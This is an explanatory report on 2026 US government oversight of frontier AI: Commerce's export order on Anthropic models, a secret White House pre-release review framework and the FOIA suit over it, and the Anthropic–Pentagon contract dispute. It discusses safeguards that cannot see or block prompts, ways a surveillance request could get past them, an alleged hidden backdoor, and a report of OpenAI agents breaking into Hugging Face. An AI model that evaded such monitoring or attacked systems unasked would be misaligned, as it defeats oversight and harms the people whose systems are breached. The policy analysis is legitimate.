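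It is harder to say whether a customer who types a request into Fable 5 and reads the answer has legally received an export. The deemed export rule applies to a release of technology, but the customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code, which stay on a server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power now.

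The Harvard Law Review essay considers how Commerce might reply. A foreign company could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. Commerce could therefore argue that access to the answers amounts to a slow release of the technology. In response, the essay compares the answers to ordinary programs. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which people mostly can't. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though someone with enough patience can reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers probably shouldn't count as a controlled release just because they could be used for distillation.

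The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or items.

The government's case is much stronger for the Anthropic staff who handle the weights than for the public. Giving a foreign engineer the weights effectively gives her the model, which is probably a release in the ordinary sense. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

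### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Reddie (2026) describes those who regained access as major US firms and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place, but he did not describe them, and he kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

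On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) confirms. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In the table, "American" includes permanent residents, whom the export rules do not count as foreign.

| | Allowed by the order of 12 June | Available in practice from 12 June | Allowed from 26 June | Available from 1 July |
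|---|---|---|---|---|
| American members of the public | Fable 5 | Neither | Fable 5, but still switched off | Fable 5 |
| Foreign members of the public | Neither | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |
| Foreign staff of the listed organisations | Neither | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Neither | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, the version of the same system with more safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted any filter. But for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could legally use Mythos 5 and not the safer Fable 5.

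In a brief public explanation on X, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic promised the government more than it had given before. It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. After the controls ended, it continued to consult the government about giving Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

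Congress learned of the order after the fact. On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding of a military intelligence risk, who had evaluated the model, whether other public models had the same ability, and when the department had first raised its concerns with Anthropic. They offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The members had asked about this point because the 2018 act describes an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies.

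Foreign politicians were mainly concerned about depending on AI that others control. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when access was cut off. British regulators had played no part in the decision.

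On 6 October Anthropic broadened access by opening a larger verification programme, in which security professionals apply for one of three published tiers. It moved the Glasswing members into this programme. Ordinary customers can buy a later version of the public model, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

### Scientists with foreign passports

For a laboratory, the clause about employees was probably the most disruptive part of the order. Letting a French researcher on a work visa in San Francisco use Fable 5 counted as exporting it to France. A colleague with a green card could keep using the model, whatever their country of birth. Anthropic did not give the number of staff affected in either of its statements.

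The export rule also affected daily work outside the chat window. National Law Review (2026) warns companies that their internal tools, coding systems and AI agents may send requests to a restricted model without the user noticing. A foreign employee who used such a tool could break the rule indirectly. This is awkward for any business, and especially for Anthropic, whose models write much of its code. The company would have had to check which of its own systems called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and which employees could trigger them.

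The timing made this worse because Anthropic needed its experts to study the jailbreak and build a better filter, and the order barred the foreign ones from using the model they were supposed to protect. Between 12 and 26 June, a foreign safety researcher could legally discuss the problem in general terms but needed a licence to test a repair on Fable 5. The exemption of 26 June eased this restriction for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, but the restriction on Fable 5 lasted until the order ended.

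Groves's compartments in the Manhattan Project at least divided people by task, whereas a nationality rule separates people who do the same task. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will betray a secret. Such a rule would have kept the whole British team away from the design of the bomb, including the spy Klaus Fuchs, by then a British citizen, but let in his fellow spy Ted Hall, who was born in New York. Governments have some reason to consider nationality, since a foreign state can put pressure on citizens with family at home. That justifies examining particular people and countries, but the June order treated Canadians and Russians alike.

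A company that expects another such order can prepare by recording every employee's citizenship, keeping foreign staff off its most capable models, or hiring fewer foreigners. Each precaution would leave it with fewer people to find its mistakes. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American research group, warned that the order might also discourage laboratories from being open with officials about their models. Anthropic promised officials more information after the order, but it was trying to get its models back at the time.

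## The unpublished White House framework for reviewing AI models

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new AI models. Officials finished the detailed rules, which they call the framework, around the end of July. According to a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy, they have shared these rules with some AI companies but not with the public or Congress. Protect Democracy had asked for the text under FOIA. On 30 October 2026 the White House refused to release any of it.

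### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long. Much of it is about protecting government computers and essential services such as hospitals and banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

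Section 3, on new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework for dealing with the developers of any "covered frontier model". The benchmarking process tests how good models are at advanced cyber operations and sets the threshold at which a model is covered.

The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers. He must consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency, but he does not need their agreement. The NSA is an understandable choice because few agencies know as much about breaking into computers. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it can learn from the tests which models would be useful for its own work. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities,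 so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose these partners together.

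The 30 days therefore end when selected customers get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 September. The trusted partners might get it on 1 October and the public weeks or months later, because the order doesn't limit the time between those two releases. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could give the government only a week and still be within the order's terms.

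The order's text classifies only the benchmarking process, and agencies may still share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order also allows confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, but these apply to the government's access to a model and protect the developer's property. The order neither makes the framework itself secret nor requires officials to publish it.

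According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI" before the order, referring to the agency that approves medicines before sale. The last part of Section 3 rules this out. Nothing in the section may be read as authorising a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

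This clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it only rules out a licensing power under Section 3. Officials can still use their powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did on 12 June when it required Anthropic to get an export licence. Under another clause, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a developer who felt pressed into the voluntary review could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

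The lobbying firm BGR recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the president was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. He later signed a scaled-back version in private. Both versions described the framework as voluntary and excluded mandatory licensing. BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), gave more weight to the classified tests at the NSA and the government-managed review period.

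### The civilian testers

The government already had a way to test models early. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the institute and Britain's AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings.

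The order does not mention CAISI. The head of its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is consulted on the design of the new system but is not among the officials whom the NSA's director must consult about which models are covered.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. In November the Associated Press examined the centre in a story that El Comercio published in Spanish as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. By then the centre had a new name, with the initials CAISSI, but no permanent director. It had hired one in April and dismissed them within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

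Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. The Associated Press compared the centre with the agency that crashes cars into walls to test their safety and shares the results with the public.

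The secrecy of the NSA's tests does more harm now that CAISI no longer publishes its own test results. If it did, outsiders could at least compare a company's system card with a government test of the same model, even without seeing the classified results.

### The first trusted partners

Officials were choosing trusted partners before the framework existed. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Meanwhile, OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 to selected customers at the government's request, with wider access to follow.

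Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites a CNBC report of 26 June on this request, and describes OpenAI's consent as the result of "informal negotiation rather than any public order". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed two months later, alleges "on information and belief" that OpenAI had made a private agreement with the government. Lawyers use this phrase for a claim they believe but cannot vouch for from direct knowledge. Protect Democracy could not describe the agreement's terms.

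The government provided some official evidence in October, when it listed emails in which it had told AI companies which partners it had cleared. The earliest email is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The list also includes a Commerce Department letter, possibly the one of 26 June about Mythos 5.

It is hard to tell how freely OpenAI agreed. Less than two weeks earlier, the government had in effect shut down a competitor's best models, and any company would have had that in mind when officials called. But nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI. The company may also have thought a slow release was sensible, as it had with GPT-2.

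### Gold Eagle

The order's other new institution is the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon launched it on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. Companies take part voluntarily.

If several companies scan the same program with AI tools, its maker may receive the same report several times while nobody scans another program. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates who scans what, confirms that the flaws are real, decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute them. The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun receiving reports from various industries.

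Secrecy about unrepaired flaws is easy to defend, but the White House also did not disclose the participating companies, their terms of participation, or the law that authorises the programme. The terms matter because the NSA helped set up the programme. The order mentions only finding and repairing flaws, so without the terms a company cannot tell whether the NSA may use a reported flaw against foreign systems before the repair is ready.

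Gold Eagle also needs Congress to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about threats. This protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and the latest extension ran until 30 September 2026. At the launch, a senior official conceded that without another extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Members of Congress had not seen the programme's terms when they voted on the protection. In August the Senate voted to extend it to 11 December, while the House passed a bill without an extension.

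### How the framework became known

The order's 60-day deadline was 1 August. On 3 August Axios reported that the administration had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents. Its source was an unnamed White House official, who said that just because things were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The introduction to Protect Democracy's complaint calls the unnamed official's statement an announcement by the White House, which makes it sound more formal than it was. The government has listed a document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, so the official is no longer the only source for the completion date. The claim that the framework is unclassified still comes only from the official, and the government has since said in the lawsuit that it is classified.

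Protect Democracy alleges that officials have shared the framework with a select group of AI companies. This is very plausible, because developers need to know the rules to follow them. It is less clear what the rules require, which developers have accepted them and which models they cover. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the rules as applying to certain models whose code is not public. The order makes no such distinction, and Protect Democracy gives no source for it.

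### The request and the lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework and the terms of participation in Gold Eagle. It also asked which companies were involved or invited, and what legal authority the government relied on, for both programmes.

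Protect Democracy asked the agencies to hurry because Congress would soon have to vote on the liability protection and because new models appear every few weeks or months. By the end of an ordinary lawsuit, the government might have reviewed several models under rules that nobody outside could examine. On 17 August the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that the office had not committed to a date and that the organisation had appealed the next day.

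It sued on 1 September, a few days before the normal limit of 20 working days ran out, because the agencies had not granted faster treatment. It asked for an injunction and submitted supporting declarations from several people, including Josh Becker, a California state senator, and Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press.

The science office released the first records within two weeks, but almost all the text in the 132 pages was redacted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, published some of the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). He could learn little from the records except that Michael Kratsios, the director of the science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

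On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms of Gold Eagle, documents identifying trusted partners, and records of legal authority. The two sides reached an agreement that month. On 30 October the cyber director's office refused to produce the key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

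The fullest account of the refusal is in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a small news site, but it worked from the government's letter and the Vaughn index that came with it. A Vaughn index, named after a 1970s court case, describes each withheld document and gives the reason for withholding it, so that the other side can contest it. The office found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, on behalf of all four defendants and withheld them all.

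| Withheld record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (internal and privileged documents) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

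The index contains no record of the terms for Gold Eagle. There may be no written terms, the search may have missed them, or they may be at an agency that Protect Democracy did not sue, such as Homeland Security or the NSA. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### Whether the exemptions fit

Exemption 1, which covers national security, applies only to properly classified information. In August an official implied that the framework was unclassified, and the order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. Protect Democracy had relied on both points and told the court that it was not asking for classified benchmarks or thresholds.

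The government could still be right, because the seven pages may quote the NSA's threshold, which would make at least part of them sensitive. Officials may also have classified the document after August. The 2009 classification order let them do this even after a FOIA request, if a senior official took part and they considered each document separately. The office claimed in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. Under the 2009 order, the test was "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret and "serious damage" for Secret, so it is unclear which level the office meant.

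The government's weakest claim is that it cannot release any part of the document. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt passages. The published order already describes the framework's three main functions and the 30-day period. A seven-page document that puts them into practice presumably repeats some of this, and releasing the repeated information would not give anyone an advantage over the United States. A judge can read the pages in private and decide, although American courts usually defer to the government on national security.

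The office relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the same law that Gold Eagle needs, to invoke Exemption 3, which covers information that another law keeps secret. The act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, such as a bank's report of a new attack. It is less clear how the act covers rules that the government wrote itself. The partner lists came partly from companies, but a customer's name is not ordinarily information about a threat.

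Exemption 5, which covers internal documents, fits the draft order well. According to the index, the draft contains a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and governments need to be able to take legal advice and change their minds in private. The exemption fits the framework less well, because courts generally stop protecting deliberations once an agency has adopted the result as its policy, and a document that officials have given to outside companies is no longer purely internal. The government also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents, so much may depend on how closely the president or his senior advisers were involved.

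The case for withholding information is probably strongest for the trusted partners' names. The government explained that it had derived them from confidential customer lists that companies had given the cyber director's office. Competitors could use such lists to lure customers away. The explanation also suggests that developers propose their own customers and the government clears them. Some of the names may not be very secret, however, because Anthropic named its launch partners for Mythos Preview, and some of them may be on the later lists.

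The only record that the government identified on the framework's legal authority is the draft order, written more than two months before officials finished the framework. The simplest explanation is that officials thought a voluntary programme needed no special law. The government may ask companies for favours, and they may refuse. Protect Democracy argues that the programme is voluntary only in name. It calls the framework part of a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and cites the June order against Anthropic as evidence of what can happen to a company that disagrees with the government. Outsiders could assess this argument much more easily if they could read what the framework asks for and what happens when a developer declines.

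### American tests before British ones

In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US authorities test new models before Britain's AISI does. There is no public evidence that either company complied.

The request would be consistent with the order. If AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", a developer that uses the framework gives the US government access for up to 30 days and gives AISI access only afterwards. But the order does not name AISI or any other foreign body, and the framework could either include AISI as a trusted partner or exclude it.

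The delay appeals to American officials because they would learn what a model can do in a cyberattack before any foreign government, even a friendly one. AISI would have up to 30 fewer days to find problems before a model's release, unless the company postponed the release, in which case AISI would only do its testing later. AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, and it published its tests of Mythos Preview while CAISI was ceasing to publish. A delay to AISI's work would therefore also affect Americans who rely on its reports.

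### What publication would risk, and whom secrecy favours

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Several parts of the system seem worth hiding. Publishing the NSA's test questions would spoil the tests. A published threshold would let a developer aim just below it. Foreign governments could also learn from it what the NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps what it can defend against. A list of trusted partners would show thieves which companies to break into if they wanted to use an unreleased model, and unauthorised use of Mythos Preview has already been reported.

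These reasons apply to questions, thresholds and names, but much less well to the procedure: how a developer applies, how long each step takes, what a trusted partner must do to qualify, and whether anyone can appeal. The NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s was also voluntary and dealt with sensitive material, but researchers could read its rules and appeal to a committee.

Without a published procedure, outside evaluators do not know what the government already tests. Protect Democracy gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Evaluators and companies are trying to prevent another such break-in, but they cannot tell whether the framework tests for this behaviour or whether their own fixes conflict with its requirements. The order gives some reason to doubt that the framework tests for it, because the classified benchmarks measure how well a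 model can attack, not whether it attacks without being asked.

The secrecy also helps large companies. A developer that already talks to the White House can learn the rules and plan its releases around them, while a new developer may not find out what officials expect until its model is nearly finished. A customer with early access, such as a bank, can repair its systems weeks before a competitor that does not know the programme exists. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source programmers seem to have no way to become trusted partners, although much of the world's software depends on their work.

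The FOIA request's most serious charge is that nobody can check for favouritism. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies, including AI developers and their customers, gave to his political causes. Protect Democracy fears that such payments could influence who gets favourable treatment. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, accused the president of being "too busy cashing in" to protect jobs or national security.

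Neither has produced evidence that a donor received early access in return for money. Such evidence would be hard to find, because the participants' names, the criteria and the refusals are all secret. Protect Democracy wants the government to release the names, but an inspector general or a congressional committee could privately compare the lists of partners and donors. Publishing the criteria would also help, since a rejected company could then see whether it met them.

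## Anthropic and the Pentagon: what a developer may know about military use

Under the White House framework, officials can study a developer's model before its release. Once the armed forces run a model on a classified network, the developer has to ask them how it is being used. Anthropic's terms forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for two purposes, but the company could not directly check whether anyone was doing so. A dispute over those terms went to court in 2026, and both sides had to explain there how the arrangement works.

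### How Claude gets onto a classified network

Much of what the public knows comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Her technical account is based largely on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector work, but the government offered no evidence against the declaration and relied on part of it.

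A company first needs its own security clearance, and Anthropic got one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting. It also made Claude Gov, a separate family of models for national security users, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

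After approval, the Pentagon and its contractors run the model, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. The model does not change until the Pentagon decides to install a replacement that Anthropic has trained.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, monitors its use for harmful activity, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov keeps some of the training, but its monitoring software only gives each prompt a risk score. The software cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, two limits that were purely contractual.

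An analyst might give Claude a purchased file of phone locations and ask for a list of everyone who regularly visits a certain address. The request looks much the same whether the visitors are foreign spies or American protesters, so Claude might well answer it. Anthropic would see neither the prompt nor its score, and would have to learn of any breach from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press. It could then complain, sue or refuse to supply newer models, but the installed model would keep running.

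Employees with clearances may learn more than the company as a whole, for instance when the Pentagon asks for help with a fault. But they can share classified details only with people who also have a clearance and a need to know. An engineer who learned that Claude had misread an intercepted message could not describe the case to an uncleared colleague who trains the next model. She might also be unable to tell the executive who decides whether a customer has broken the contract.

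Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over limits, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. That could mean Claude worked well, or that reports of classified failures did not reach the company. Civilian complaints did reach it. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic fixed the problem after hearing about it.

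### Two limits and a deadline

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for objecting to autonomous weapons and to mass surveillance. He thought weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement might one day be critical for national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He offered joint research on reliability, which the Pentagon did not accept. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law, under which the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements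 and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a picture of any person's life.

The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, added that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. But Amodei was worried that the government would analyse records it may lawfully buy, and a promise to obey the law does not rule that out.

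On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, kept exchanging drafts. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Anthropic would then have learned of a sensitive use as it happened, though whoever answered the call would have needed a clearance and enough detail to decide. Michael later described the suggestion as a demand for an approval role in military operations.

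Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without Anthropic's limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest draft contained "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

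Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Formal notice of the designation arrived later that day.

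A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could expose its systems to spying or sabotage. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the label to an American company. Michael justified it in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, perhaps through a hidden backdoor. In court the government backed away from the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

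The government also retreated from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, conceding that no statute supported it. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (Wiley Connect), the government gave further assurances about one of the two laws Hegseth had cited. Under that law, contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool to write software for a military system.

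### The question about an operation

Press reports linked the dispute to the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Michael's memo of 2 March is good evidence that a question about some operation contributed to the dispute. He gave as one of his reasons that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. Two weeks later he told the court that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software.

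Lin could not tell from the Pentagon's records whether the executive's worry was about Claude's ability to do the job, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use.

The identification of the operation comes from press reports. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic itself put the articles that named Maduro's capture into the court record. Submitting an article to a court does not mean vouching for everything in it. RedState, a conservative site, also writes that Anthropic "raised concerns" about the operation, which goes further than the evidence Lin described.

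The executive had asked a vendor the question, rather than the people using Claude. A developer that cannot see prompts has few ways other than asking to check whether users are following its terms. The Pentagon treated the question itself as a reason for distrust, so other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had invoked two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin suspended the government's measures in the California case. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. Its judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon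 obtained AI during an active war, and thought the risk to Anthropic was mainly financial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

The trade publication MeriTalk explained that Anthropic could not take part in defence contracts but could work for other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. Meanwhile, other officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its Mythos model. In June the Commerce Department imposed its export order on two newer models.

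| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may manipulate the technology |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| First ruling | Designation suspended, 26 March | Designation left in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |

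Lin ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law covered covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

The D.C. Circuit's majority read the other law more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. He saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

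One court found that Anthropic could not access Claude, and the other found that it could manipulate the model. Both can be right, because Anthropic shapes the model before delivery and loses access afterwards. The Pentagon's own tests should catch many unwanted refusals, but no set of test prompts can cover everything that might happen in a war.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. The majority accepted that a different law could require a different result in California. But it also rejected the retaliation claim and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Lin had found, from largely the same events, that the government wanted to make an example of a critic.

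Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Under the majority's reading, being open about its restrictions gives a supplier little legal protection. The supplier has an incentive to drop them or mention them as little as possible, although a restriction the Pentagon discovered later would presumably count against it too.

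On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

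### What other developers accepted

At the meeting in February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. Amodei, whose company was losing the Pentagon as a customer, wrote in an internal memo published by The Information that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater".

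Unlike a contractual ban, a technical safeguard can block a request that the developer never sees. But it has to judge the request from what the user types, so the analyst with the phone records might get past it as easily as past Claude's training.

The Pentagon later reached agreements with OpenAI, SpaceX, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to put commercial models on its classified networks, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026). If officials followed Hegseth's January order, all of these contracts allow any lawful use, though the companies may have negotiated other safeguards. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in their personal capacities.

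### The War Horse's request

The public can request some information that the developer cannot get. Prompts and answers that the Pentagon keeps may be federal records, which are subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). On 31 July 2026 The War Horse, a non-profit newsroom that covers the military, requested records of how senior defence officials use generative AI. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a legal group, sued on its behalf on 15 September, about two and a half weeks after the usual deadline of 20 working days for a response.

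The request covers Hegseth, his deputy, the under secretaries and assistant secretaries, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, and key advisers. The War Horse wants to know whether any of them have typed classified or other sensitive information into commercial AI tools, whose owners might then store it. Its lawyers point out that at least one senior official has publicly described using such tools daily and that Hegseth urges all personnel to use AI, but they have not claimed to know of a case in which an official entered sensitive information.

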